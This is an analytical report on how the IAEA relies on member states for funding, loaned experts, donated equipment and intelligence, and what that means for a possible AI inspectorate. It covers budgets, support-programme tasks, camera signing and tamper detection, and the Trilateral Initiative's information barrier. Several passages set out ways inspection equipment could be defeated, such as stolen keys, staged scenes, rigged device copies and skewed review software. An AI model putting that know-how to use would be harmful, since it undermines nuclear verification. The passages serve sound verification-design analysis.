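# How International Inspectorates Depend on Member States for Equipment, Expertise and Intelligence

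## What an inspectorate takes from its member states

An international inspectorate checks whether states or companies keep rules they have agreed to. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is based in Vienna and had 182 member states in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa*. The IAEA promotes civil uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear plants to check that no government diverts their material to weapons. It has inspectors, laboratories outside Vienna and a large stock of instruments, but no enrichment plant to train its people in, no reconnaissance satellites and no spies. It turns to its member states, which it also inspects, for all three.

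The IAEA's dependence on its member states also matters for artificial intelligence, because people who want an international AI inspectorate often use the IAEA as their model. A new inspectorate would start with less equipment, expertise and intelligence of its own than the IAEA has now.

### What a safeguards agreement allows

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and its right to carry them out in a country comes from an agreement with the government. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept inspection only at facilities they offer for it. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness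 and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force at the end of June 2025.

The routine resembles an audit. The government reports how much uranium and plutonium the country holds, where, and in what form. Inspectors visit the plants, count and measure the material, take samples, and check the cameras and seals they left on earlier visits. Analysts in Vienna then compare the results with the government's report. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 seals and over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

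The inspectors are part of the Secretariat, the IAEA's staff. The Board of Governors appoints the Director General, who heads the Secretariat, for four years with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members. In the Secretariat, a state evaluation group for each country assesses everything the IAEA knows about that country. The Secretariat reports its conclusions to the Board once a year.

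The Board, which consists of 35 member states, decides whether a state is in breach. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board confirms the breach, it calls on the state to put it right and informs all members, the United Nations Security Council and the General Assembly. On its own authority, it can do little more than stop technical assistance or ask for the return of materials and equipment.

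Membership of the IAEA's Board of Governors depends partly on technical rank. Each outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member in any region those ten don't cover, and the General Conference elects another 22. So the governments with the best nuclear laboratories to lend also tend to sit on the Board that judges compliance.

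### The rules in the Statute

The IAEA takes technical support and information from its member states. Technical support means money, staff, instruments, laboratory time and places to train. Inspectors decide where to use a donated detector, and someone other than the donor can test it. Information means what one government tells the IAEA about another, such as a satellite photograph, a customs record or a document that an agent stole. The IAEA may not learn how the supplying government obtained such an item, or what else that government has but hasn't shared.

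The IAEA's 1956 Statute covers nuclear fuel, which its drafters expected the agency to store and distribute, at length but has very little on the help that inspectors now depend on.

Article VII requires the IAEA to keep its permanent staff "to a minimum", which made outside specialists likely from the start. Paragraph F is the main protection against foreign influence. It bars all staff, including the Director General, from seeking or accepting instructions from "any source external to the Agency" and from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on duty. Member states also undertake not to try to influence staff. Paragraph F contains no rule about who pays a staff member's salary. In recruitment, competence and integrity come first, but the IAEA must also give "due regard" to member states' contributions and to geographical spread.

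Article VIII of the IAEA Statute favours the supplier of information in two ways. Each member "should", not "shall", make available whatever would be helpful, and only "in the judgement of the member". The next paragraph, on scientific results from projects that the IAEA has assisted, uses "shall". Because the member alone judges what is helpful, a government can send one photograph and withhold nine without breaking any rule. The drafters probably had reactor science in mind rather than intelligence. Paragraph C requires the IAEA to assemble what it receives and make it available in accessible form, which a government would not want done with a secret photograph.

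Under Article X of the IAEA Statute, members "may make available to the Agency services, equipment, and facilities" that would help it. The article neither obliges them to offer anything nor stops them from attaching conditions. Under Article IX, a member that supplies nuclear material has no right to choose the project that will use it, but Article X has no such clause for equipment or laboratory time. Two other provisions give the IAEA some leeway. Under Article XIII, it reimburses members for what they provide unless the Board and the member agree otherwise, so on paper free contributions are the exception. Under Article III, it may acquire its own equipment whenever what is otherwise available is inadequate or comes "only on terms it deems unsatisfactory", though it needs the money to do so.

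Under Article XIV, all members share the cost of safeguards on a scale based on the United Nations' own, and a member two years behind with its payments normally loses its vote. The Board may also accept voluntary contributions, which go into a general fund that it spends with the General Conference's approval. This provision alone gives donors no say over the spending. An IAEA document lists two sets of more detailed rules from 1959, covering voluntary money and gifts of services, equipment and facilities respectively. Today contributions outside the regular budget are often earmarked for a purpose, and the IAEA invites donors to choose a field to support. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA's safeguards department asks governments for sustained funding in specific areas, such as training and laboratories.

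### Why dependence grew after 1991

The IAEA could work with these thin rules in its first decades because its inspectors had only to check whether the nuclear material in a government's accounts was still there. An early article in the IAEA's bulletin describes the limits set by the agreements that followed the NPT. Inspectors could normally check a plant only at "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA had agreed on. The agreements also capped the inspection effort and required a state to supply only the minimum of information that safeguards needed. Inspectors could still check the accounts within these limits.

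In 1991, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that the government had never declared, even though Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Years of checking the declared material had not exposed the programme.

Between 1991 and 1993, the Board responded by asking the Director General to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and by approving the voluntary provision of further information (IAEA, 2013). The IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) gives the overall aim as the ability to detect and get access to nuclear activities that a state should have declared but had not.

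The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997, brought new legal powers. A state may add it, as a separate agreement, to its safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol in force must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and exports of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the strategic points at short notice and take environmental samples there by wiping surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past nuclear work.

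The protocol also lets the IAEA seek a "broader conclusion" about a state, which Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* explains as a finding that declared material remains in peaceful use and that there is no indication of anything undeclared. According to an EU statement to the Board, the IAEA reached that finding for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. In mid-2025, another 47 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force.

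It is harder to check that a state's accounts are complete than that they are correct, because an undeclared building does not appear in them. Somebody has to suggest where to look, and then a laboratory has to find a few specks of uranium on a cotton cloth. In the early 1990s governments owned nearly all the means of doing either: the high-resolution satellites, the intelligence services, the export-licence files, and the weapons laboratories long experienced in trace analysis. The protocol did little to change who owned them. It mostly obliges a state to report about itself. Except for exports, each state still decides under Article VIII what to pass on about other states.

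### Selection, error, withdrawal and leakage

A supplier can affect an inspectorate through selection, error, withdrawal or leakage, even without acting in bad faith. These four categories are this report's own, not the IAEA's.

A member state influences what the inspectorate examines by choosing what to supply. An intelligence tip does this openly, but technical advice can do it too. To decide where to look hardest, IAEA analysts estimate how long a state would need to produce roughly enough material for one bomb along each possible path. A path of two years or less draws more frequent and more intensive checks than a path of five years. The analysts base their estimates on a model secret plant with standard processing times, and the IAEA discloses that experts from 13 member states and the European Commission helped to define it. If those experts had made the model plant slower, some states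 could now be receiving fewer visits. There is no sign that anyone tried to skew the model, and a group with both American and Russian members would be hard to bias in one direction.

Error means wrong or slanted input, whether accidental or deliberate. A laboratory might, for example, contaminate a sample and report uranium that was never at the site. The IAEA shares its samples with a network that has 26 qualified laboratories in member states, and it regularly runs exercises to compare their results. This is a good defence against a careless laboratory because an unusual result stands out. Intelligence is harder to check this way because an inspectorate seldom has that many reports to compare.

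A supplier can withdraw its help. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA held 34 training courses away from its headquarters, mostly at members' nuclear facilities, and it says these courses "rely heavily" on the sites and people that governments provide. If the hosts stopped offering their facilities, a new inspector might see an enrichment plant for the first time on a real inspection. Inspections would continue for a while, because the regular budget pays for them, but instruments and skills would later fall behind. The department is looking for steadier donors, which suggests that it takes this danger seriously. Even the fear of losing help can lead an inspectorate to avoid offending a supplier.

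Leakage occurs when confidential findings reach the supplier. Lee Gossick, then executive director for operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the commissioners in a memorandum that two NRC specialists would soon be helping the IAEA section that evaluates how well safeguards work, at no cost to the agency. They would have "a privileged position", he wrote, in a "highly sensitive area in which the NRC has considerable interest". In the next paragraph he assured the commissioners that NRC staff would keep working to obtain information about how the IAEA carried out safeguards.

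The memorandum is evidence that the specialists had an opportunity to pass on information and that the NRC wanted it, but not that either specialist did so. The NRC also had a legitimate reason to be curious, since it licenses American nuclear exports and needs to know whether inspections abroad work. Another NRC paper proposes getting some of the same information more openly, through nuclear trade agreements that would require the importing country to tell the United States about its inspection problems once the Board has heard of serious deficiencies there.

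The IAEA guards against leaks through Article VII.F of its Statute and a confidentiality regime that the Board approved in 1997, when the Additional Protocol was about to bring in more sensitive data. Staff see only what they need for their work, and the most sensitive files are kept on a network with no connection to the internet. These controls work against outsiders and curious staff, but are less effective against a specialist on loan from a member state who needs the files for their work.

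### What refusal would cost

Refusing help from member states also carries risks for an inspectorate. Governments rarely search for other countries' secret plants without a motive. If an inspectorate rejected a photograph of an unknown plant because the government offering it had a motive, it would miss the plant.

An inspectorate can buy some of what it needs. The IAEA now buys satellite images from commercial firms, and its analysts can choose them from the seller's catalogue without relying on a government's selection. Its safeguards department also has about 55,600 items on its own equipment register, which cost it over €259 million. But no firm sells practice time in a working reprocessing plant or a report from inside a foreign ministry. Member states are often the only source of such help, and the state that provides it may be under inspection itself. Gulf News reports that the United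 Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for the fourth year running and also runs a programme that supplies the IAEA with expertise and resources. That overlap does not make the conclusion wrong, and the IAEA could hardly avoid such overlaps because it inspects almost every state that could help it.

Much therefore depends on whether the IAEA can test what it accepts. Technicians in Vienna can take apart a donated camera, but a document from an intelligence service needs corroboration from an independent source. If the programme is hidden, the only government able to provide supporting evidence may be the one that supplied the document.

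## National support programmes for nuclear safeguards

Most of the technical help that governments give the IAEA's inspectors comes through Member State Support Programmes. Each national programme has its own budget and gives the IAEA's safeguards department money, staff, equipment, research or training. Governments join voluntarily and decide which tasks to take on.

### From one programme to 24

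The United States set up the first programme in the 1970s, when agreements under the NPT were bringing many more plants under inspection. The International Safeguards Project Office at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research centre, coordinates the programme. It receives the IAEA's requests, looks for American laboratories, companies or specialists who could meet them, and manages the work. Inspectors in Vienna therefore deal mainly with technical people, but a committee of federal agencies decides which requests to accept, and the government controls the money.

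Other governments followed. There were 22 programmes in January 2022, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, which sets out the work the department wanted outside help with. By January 2026 there were 24, belonging to 23 states and the European Commission, according to the IAEA's paper on its priorities for donors (STR-410).

All five recognised nuclear powers, including China and Russia, run support programmes. Three-quarters of the programmes belong to the other 18 states, among them Argentina, Brazil, Japan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. Article IV of the IAEA Statute bases the agency on the sovereign equality of its members, but only about one member in eight runs a programme. South Africa has the only one in Africa. The main reason so few members run programmes is probably that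 governments without nuclear laboratories have little technical help to offer.

In the year to June 2025, the programmes supported 281 tasks in 28 technical areas, according to the IAEA. The German programme, for example, delivered software for a new handheld radiation detector, and the American programme handed over a system that measures the amount and enrichment of uranium in cylinders at an enrichment plant. More than 60 active tasks involve training inspectors and other staff.

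### How a task runs

A task starts inside the safeguards department, where staff in every division propose capabilities that the department lacks. Section heads and directors rank the proposals by how much each capability would improve detection, how much time or money it would save, whether the benefit justifies the effort, how serious the problem is and how soon the department needs a solution. Senior managers then approve the list.

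The January 2026 list has about 80 entries, 17 of which the IAEA marks as top priorities. These include inspecting small reactors, tracking casks of spent fuel in transit, dating uranium and plutonium particles, and giving analysts artificial intelligence tools. Each entry describes a result without specifying the method, so a donor can influence how the IAEA solves a problem, even though IAEA staff chose the problem.

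Under the IAEA plan for 2022–2023, staff then write a proposal for a specific task, the department approves it, and a coordination team sends it to the support programmes. Donors have no formal power to rewrite the proposal at this point, but they do discuss ideas with the IAEA informally. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA held 41 meetings with 22 of the programmes to review current and proposed work. An IAEA official who learns at such a meeting that no donor will pay for an idea has little reason to write a proposal for it.

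The programme then accepts or declines. The donor has the most power at this stage, and Article X of the Statute leaves it free to decline. If it does, the IAEA can try another programme, look for money in its regular budget or go without.

If a programme accepts, the IAEA appoints a task officer and the programme names a contact. The task officer consults the contact and settles the plan. Both sides carry it out, write status reports and meet to review progress. Either side could stop the work at this stage, since the programme controls the money and usually the laboratory, and the IAEA can conclude that the result will be of no use to it.

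When a task has met its objective, the task officer writes a final report on its results and how the department is using them. All the parties, including the donor, must agree that the task is complete, but the IAEA alone decides whether inspectors may use a new instrument.

The Swedish, Finnish and Australian support programmes recently helped develop a robot for inspecting spent-fuel ponds. Spent fuel gives off a faint blue light under water, known as Cherenkov light, which inspectors use to check whether someone has removed rods from a fuel assembly. The Swedish and Finnish programmes supported tests of the robot at several nuclear facilities, and the Australian programme developed software that lets it work with less human control. The IAEA then authorised the robot, which has since checked ponds at several facilities. The three governments helped voluntarily, but the robot could not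 enter service without the IAEA's approval.

### Specialists on loan

A programme may pay for a cost-free expert, a temporary consultant or a junior professional officer (a specialist at the start of their career) to work for the IAEA. A cost-free expert is free to the IAEA because a government pays. The expert works on the IAEA's problems under an IAEA manager, and often has skills that the department needs for only a few years.

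Article VII.F of the Statute, which bans outside instructions and disclosure, applies to experts who take up IAEA appointments as it does to other staff. Their duties to the sponsor are ordinary professional ones. They may still belong to a national laboratory that expects them back, and their next promotion may depend on people there. Even if Article VII.F stops a sponsor from giving orders, an expert may still wonder how a finding will be received at home.

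Much of what an expert learns isn't confidential. Someone who has spent two years in Vienna knows which measurements the IAEA finds difficult, how its managers make decisions and which proposals they are likely to welcome. They can use that knowledge at home without disclosing confidential files. It helps the national programme make better offers, but it could also help a plant operator see where inspections are weak. The NRC specialists Lee Gossick described to his commissioners were going to work on evaluating safeguards, where such knowledge would have been especially valuable.

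There is also a risk that experts on loan will influence which tasks the IAEA proposes. Since IAEA staff write the task proposals, an expert could help draft a request that then goes to the government paying them. The published steps of the task cycle don't rule this out. The checks against it are the expert's manager and the department's approval process. These work only if someone in the section knows enough about the subject to disagree with the expert, but the IAEA often asks for an expert because no one there has that knowledge.

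Donor-funded staff are becoming more common. *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025) lists growth in such posts as one of the main reasons staff costs rose by €50.5 million across the agency. The safeguards department is also seeking donors for up to 20 junior technical posts. Permanent staff would avoid some of the conflicts of loyalty, but their salaries would have to come from the regular budget.

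### What the regular budget covers

Member states agreed to hold the regular budget for 2026 at its 2025 level in cash terms. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), they dropped a 3.8% annual increase that would have covered rising prices, cutting the agency's original two-year proposal by €51 million. Safeguards work has meanwhile grown, with the number of samples submitted for analysis rising by about 11% between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023.

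Nuclear verification, which consists almost entirely of safeguards, receives €171.4 million in 2026 for running costs, 39% of the IAEA's operational regular budget. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complains that safeguards take "most" of that budget and leave technical cooperation, the help the IAEA gives with civil nuclear projects, dependent on voluntary money. This exaggerates verification's share, which is the largest but less than half. Still, the complaint reflects an obstacle to raising safeguards funding, because governments that joined the IAEA for help with medicine or power have little reason to pay more for inspectors.

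Another €1.0 million from the regular budget goes to major capital investment in verification. The IAEA also needs €40.2 million for running costs and €11.1 million for capital to carry out planned verification work that the regular budget does not cover. It calls this work "unfunded" and has to find voluntary contributions for it. Donors may give more or less than these amounts.

Adding the regular and unfunded amounts gives a plan of €223.7 million for 2026, of which donors would have to provide €51.3 million, or 23%. The share varies a great deal from one kind of work to another:

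| Verification work in 2026 | Regular budget (€ million) | Unfunded (€ million) | Unfunded share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspection divisions | 68.6 | 1.4 | 2% |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 | 3.4 | 21% |
| Instruments | 25.0 | 8.7 | 26% |
| Information analysis | 14.4 | 5.2 | 27% |
| Information technology | 18.2 | 7.8 | 30% |
| Training of IAEA staff | 2.3 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Training for member states | 1.0 | 3.6 | 79% |
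| Major capital investment | 1.0 | 11.1 | 92% |

The figures are consistent with STR-410, in which the IAEA explains that its regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while improvements depend heavily on donors. Without voluntary contributions, laboratories would struggle to replace worn-out machines, and new types of plant would open before the IAEA had worked out how to inspect them.

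The figure of 23% leaves out most help in kind, which includes new equipment, software, access to nuclear plants and the work of outside experts. In its 2022–2023 plan, the IAEA writes that this help "cannot be easily tallied". Its accounts are of little use for estimating the total. For 2024 the IAEA recorded €10.2 million of contributions in kind for the entire agency, and €7.5 million of that was the use of the Vienna headquarters, which Austria provides. Years of research in a national laboratory may barely appear in those accounts.

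If each of the 281 tasks were worth an average of €50,000 a year, the donors' share would rise from 23% to 27%. At €200,000 a task, it would reach 38%. These estimates are rough because both task values are assumptions, and they count some help twice if a task meets a need that the budget already lists as unfunded. Even so, the true share could easily be a third. Some help, such as access to a working enrichment plant, cannot be priced.

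The department's unfunded needs grew from €45.7 million for 2018–2019 to €65.6 million for 2020–2021 and €69.1 million for 2022–2023. For 2026–2027 they come to €75 million in running costs alone, or €93 million with capital. The member states created much of this dependence themselves. When they refuse to raise the regular budget, which they all fund and discuss, more of the work has to be paid for with money that individual donors control.

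In STR-410 the IAEA calls sustained and predictable support "imperative". Such support would reduce the risk that a government suddenly withdraws its help, though a laboratory that relied on one government for ten years might find it harder to displease that government. The IAEA is also exploring a fund, or something similar, through which private companies could give money, services or equipment for innovation projects. Having more donors would make the IAEA less dependent on each one. But a reactor builder or uranium enrichment company that contributed would be helping to fund new methods of inspecting its own products, so the fund would need firm rules about who may give and for what.

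### Money tied to one country

A donor that pays for a better camera helps inspections in many countries, but some contributions fund work in only one. Canada and Belgium, among others, gave the IAEA money to monitor Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Canada had closed its embassy in Tehran three years before the deal, which raises the question of whether such donors were paying for extra scrutiny of a country they distrusted.

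In August 2015 the IAEA's Board, rather than individual donors such as Canada or Belgium, chose to have the agency monitor Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal for as long as they lasted. The Board authorised the Director General to do this "subject to the availability of funds", so the scale of the work depended on who was willing to pay. The IAEA's 2026 budget assigns €2.3 million of regular funds to this monitoring and lists another €4.6 million as unfunded, so donors would have to cover two-thirds of the cost.

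By contrast, the regular budget covers the whole planned cost, €10.5 million, of ordinary safeguards in Iran under its NPT agreement. Every member, including Iran, owes a share of that budget, so no government could end these inspections by withholding a donation. The Iran figures are plans from 2025. The Director General told the Board that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

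Monitoring the deal could also benefit Iran, because sanctions relief depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had kept its commitments. An underfunded team would have had more trouble confirming compliance as well as spotting a breach. Canadian and Belgian money therefore looks to me more like payment for work that the Board had ordered than a way of picking a target.

That last judgement depends on the Board having ordered the work before donors offered to fund it. A Board that approves work only "subject to the availability of funds" gives potential donors an informal veto over it. A majority could vote to monitor a country and then find that nobody will pay. Governments may also be more willing to support a resolution when they know that a friendly government has offered the money. Nobody can tell from the published budget how often this happens.

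Regular budget funding for such work has been falling slightly. For 2026 the IAEA took about €178,000 (5%) from the part of its budget that covers the Iran deal and preparations for a possible return to North Korea, and moved it to ordinary safeguards. The North Korea preparations still depend less on donors than the Iran monitoring does, with €0.9 million from the regular budget and €0.3 million unfunded.

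Routine inspections depend most on voluntary money in the five nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA selects which plants to visit from those the states offer. The 2026 budget provides €1.5 million in regular funding for verification there and lists a further €1.4 million as unfunded. Nearly half of the planned work in these states therefore depends on donors, compared with none of the work that the inspection divisions have planned elsewhere. This order of priorities makes sense because inspections cannot prevent these states from acquiring nuclear weapons, which they already have. But here a lack of donations could determine which countries' plants receive fewer visits.

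### Late payments and American decisions

The regular budget is secure only if governments pay their assessed contributions. In 2023 many paid late, and the IAEA called the resulting cash shortage "unprecedented". Payments recovered in 2024, when the agency collected 97% of that year's assessments. At the end of 2024, governments still owed €48.8 million for that year and earlier years, according to the IAEA.

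The situation seems to have worsened again in 2025, though the evidence is weak because it comes from a machine-written summary published by AllMind. The summary puts overdue contributions at roughly €135 million late that year and mentions a risk to the payroll. It does not break down the overdue total by country.

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, or roughly €110 million of the 2026 assessment, and is also the largest voluntary donor. Its payments to international organisations often arrive late in the year, or in the next one, because of the timing of the US budget. These delays may leave the IAEA short of cash even when they are not meant as punishment.

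A debt of €135 million would be more than one year's American share, so if the figure is right, either several governments were behind or the United States owed for more than one year. A member normally keeps its vote until it is two years behind, so a large payer can do a lot of damage before it faces any formal penalty.

American policy added to the uncertainty in February 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a review of US membership in all international organisations. In January 2026 he ordered a withdrawal from 66 of them, but not from the IAEA, so the United States has kept its seat, its support programme and its obligation to pay. Other members still had a year to consider what would happen if it left. They could perhaps replace the money over time, but the American laboratories, training sites and specialists, which are not counted in assessed contributions, would be harder to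 replace.

This complicates any plan to end dependence by moving work from voluntary contributions into the regular budget. The move would stop donors from choosing projects and would legally oblige every member to help fund the work, but the IAEA would still be vulnerable if a government responsible for a quarter of the budget decided not to pay.

### Do donors set the priorities?

The IAEA can point to the list of roughly 80 capabilities in STR-410 to answer the charge that donors run its agenda. IAEA staff propose the entries, and IAEA managers rank them using criteria that include effectiveness. No entry singles out a country for closer scrutiny. One names a particular plant, a Japanese reactor fuel factory still under construction, because the IAEA has to have its equipment ready before the factory opens.

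Sharing tasks among donors is a further defence, as when American and Russian experts both helped to define the model secret plant. This doesn't work when a task has a single donor, or several donors that want the same thing. The IAEA's annual safeguards report gives the total number of tasks but not the number with only one donor, which would be more useful for judging the risk.

I think donors shape priorities, mainly by deciding which ideas advance. The IAEA may rank two capabilities equally, but if five programmes offer help with one and none with the other, inspectors will get only the first. Commercial interest could easily skew offers in this way. Several donor states are developing small reactors that they hope to export, and customers will want reactors that the IAEA knows how to inspect. Support programmes are already working on designing safeguards into these reactors. The IAEA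 needs this work, but a government with a reactor to sell has more reason to pay for it than for, say, better ways of processing documents in foreign languages.

The IAEA's way of measuring success may add to this pressure. One indicator in its budget is the percentage of its fundraising priorities that receive help from support programmes or other partners. Officials can improve the score by persuading more donors to help or by leaving out needs that no donor is likely to support. STR-410 labels each capability by subject so that partners can find the areas that interest them. This is reasonable, but it also makes it easier for donors to pass over less interesting entries.

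The evidence that could settle the argument is in a database that, according to the IAEA, it shares with the programmes and that holds task proposals and each programme's decision on them. Outsiders need the IAEA's permission to see it. A public list of the proposals that every programme turned down, with confidential details removed, would show which needs go unmet and whether they have anything in common.

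## Donated equipment and national laboratories

When a support programme delivers a new surveillance camera, the IAEA must decide whether it can trust the images. The camera will run for months without an inspector present, in a plant that the inspected state controls, and engineers in another member state may well have designed it. Either government might want to falsify the images. The IAEA therefore checks that data are genuine and come from a particular instrument, which it calls authentication.

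### How the IAEA checks a camera

When the IAEA moved from analogue video to digital cameras, it field-tested a French, an American and a German system, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. It could therefore turn down one supplier and still have two others. A German design later became the common core of its equipment. Five of the surveillance systems in the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) use the DCM-14, a camera module that Germany's support programme developed.

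Relying on one module was risky even when everyone acted in good faith. In 2000 the IAEA put digital cameras in places with high neutron levels, and the radiation disrupted their electronics. Nobody had fully set out the technical requirements, tested the cameras adequately beforehand or compared their specifications with conditions at the new sites.

The German and American programmes also supported the successor, the Next Generation Surveillance System. By mid-2025 the IAEA had almost finished switching to it, so most of its cameras again share one core design.

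A new camera must pass two stages before inspectors can rely on it. In validation, the IAEA checks that the camera has all the features its design requires and works safely and securely. In authorisation, it checks that the results are good enough to use in verification. This stage includes a vulnerability assessment, in which specialists look for ways to defeat the camera. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, agency staff, outside experts or both may do this assessment. The 2011 handbook describes a stricter rule for seals, under which an independent body assesses every authorised system.

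A tester's independence from the manufacturer may not be enough, because much of the skill needed to attack such equipment is in national laboratories. If the designer and the tester came from the same country, a government that wanted a secret way into the camera could ask the tester to overlook it. A tester from a rival state would be more likely to report the weakness, but the rival would then know about it too. The IAEA also depends on donors for some of the means of checking donated equipment later on. In STR-410, it seeks outside support for detecting breaches of unattended systems and assessing their weak points.

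To protect its pictures from tampering, the camera calculates a short code from each image and digitally signs the code with a private key, a long secret number stored in its electronics. Software at the IAEA checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Some older monitoring devices shared a single secret key with the inspectorate, so anyone who copied the key at either end could forge data. With a public key, the IAEA can let others check images without enabling them to forge any.

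Anyone who stole the private key could still sign false pictures. The camera's critical electronics and light sensor therefore sit inside a sealed core that reveals attempts to open it. An IAEA bulletin article describes three layers of cryptographic protection and several more of physical tamper detection. Because the core is sealed, a technician from outside the IAEA can replace other parts without accessing the signed data.

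The Electronic Optical Sealing System, a reusable seal in the 2011 handbook, is an example of such protection. The seal sends a pulse of light round a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records every opening of the loop. Microswitches protect its case, and a foil of fine wires lines the inside to detect drilling. If the seal detects an attack, it erases its own keys, so inspectors will know that they can no longer trust it. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, keeps power available for the erasure.

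These measures protect against an intruder at the plant. The manufacturer is harder to guard against, because it could keep a copy of any key it installed. The IAEA can make such copies useless by generating new keys after delivery, provided it can trust the software that generates them.

A valid signature also does not prove that the scene was real. An operator could put a photograph of a full storage hall in front of the lens, and the camera would still sign the resulting image. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder for its DCM-14 cameras to counter this kind of tampering.

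Security specialists writing for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, argued that the IAEA adopted American equipment too readily. They complained of a long tradition of taking seals developed for use inside the United States and applying them abroad with very minor changes. Staff at American national laboratories maintained that they had modified the seals first. The critics were right that domestic and international seals do different jobs. A domestic seal mainly has to expose tampering by a dishonest employee with limited time and tools, whereas an IAEA seal may have to expose tampering by a government that controls the building and has its own laboratory. One of the critics' examples, a metal cap seal, had been in service for more than 30 years by 2011. The IAEA is now gradually replacing it with a seal that inspectors can check on the spot.

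A rigged camera could not by itself hide missing plutonium. Richter (2021) notes in *Containment and Surveillance* that cameras and seals can only indicate a possible diversion and that they complement the accounts of nuclear material. If a camera record looks wrong, inspectors settle the question by measuring the material. They rely more on cameras and seals in highly automated plants and long-term stores. Where material is difficult to measure, the IAEA normally uses two such methods together, which adds little protection if both have the same weakness.

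### Equipment shared with the inspected state

Inspected states sometimes supply the surveillance cameras that inspectors use. Under a joint-use arrangement, the IAEA shares equipment with a state, a regional authority or a plant operator. This saves money and space, and can reduce technicians' radiation dose because they service one set of instruments instead of two. The European Commission, which runs its own nuclear inspections in the European Union, agreed with the IAEA in 1992 to use common equipment. According to the IAEA, state and regional authorities supplied surveillance cameras for joint use and developed software for reviewing data from the field in the year to June 2025.

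To reach its own conclusions, the IAEA must control the "security-critical components", the parts of the equipment that could change or hide data. If someone compromises one, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the equipment's data or draw conclusions from it. The IAEA therefore needs sole control of the private keys and its own copy of the signed data, even if the state owns the camera and changes its batteries. A written agreement sets out the procedures for each case. For example, state or plant staff may attach an electronic seal if an IAEA inspector verifies it before anyone removes it.

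The software used to review surveillance images needs as much care as the cameras. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning software at seven facilities in Canada, where it greatly reduces the time inspectors spend on review. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with it. But a state that trained such software on pictures of its own plant could make it miss a certain kind of container, and the signature on every image would still be valid. The IAEA can guard against this by testing the software on images the supplier has never seen, including staged removals of material.

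Sharing can also leak information to the operator. The IAEA collects data on the condition of its equipment to spot failures and tampering early. An operator who received the same data would know when a camera had stopped working, perhaps days before an inspector could reach the plant.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the information barrier

Sharing a detector whose readings the inspector must not see is much harder than sharing a joint-use camera, which films things the operator can already see. The IAEA, Russia and the United States worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. After the Cold War, both countries had plutonium that they no longer needed for weapons, and they wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that it would never be used in weapons again. Some of this plutonium was still in weapon components, whose shape, mass and exact composition were secret.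 The NPT also forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, and a full measurement by international inspectors could have revealed part of a weapon design.

The inspector had to trust that the detector's reading was true, and the host had to trust that the detector revealed nothing else. Precautions that reassured one side worried the other. An inspector would prefer to bring the detector from Vienna, study the raw data and take the detector home, while the host would prefer to build the detector, keep it and destroy the data. Inspectors and hosts would have the same conflict over trusted devices for inspecting secret AI models.

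The participants proposed an information barrier, in which detectors and a computer sit inside a shielded enclosure with the container of plutonium. The computer compares the readings with agreed limits, and the inspector outside sees only a green or red light for each property. Gamma-ray measurements show whether plutonium is present and whether it is weapons-grade, which here meant it had fewer than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239. Neutron measurements, combined with the gamma-ray result, show whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. If anyone opens the enclosure during a measurement, the power cuts out and the memory clears.

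Before measuring a secret object, the inspector can test the device on plutonium whose composition isn't secret and look at the full readings. The host could also supply several copies of the device and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The inspector can't take apart a device that has measured a weapon component, because it might still contain secret data.

Suppose the host supplies ten copies and has rigged five. The inspector chooses one at random to use and another to dismantle. The host succeeds if the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles an unrigged one, and the chance of that is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the inspector dismantles three copies, the host's best option is to rig two, and its chance of success drops to about 13%. These figures assume that the inspector's experts would recognise a rigged copy when they opened it. If they could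 not recognise a flaw in the design of a chip, the host could put it in all ten copies and succeed every time.

The information barrier has other limits. Any piece of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass would pass the test, so a green light doesn't prove that an object came from a warhead. A red light could mean cheating or a faulty detector, and the inspector can't look at the readings to find out which. The Trilateral Initiative produced a draft agreement and equipment designs, but neither Russia nor the United States brought such an agreement into force. The work was less convincing on how an outsider could trust a device built by the host than on how to build one that keeps a secret.

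### From swipe to result

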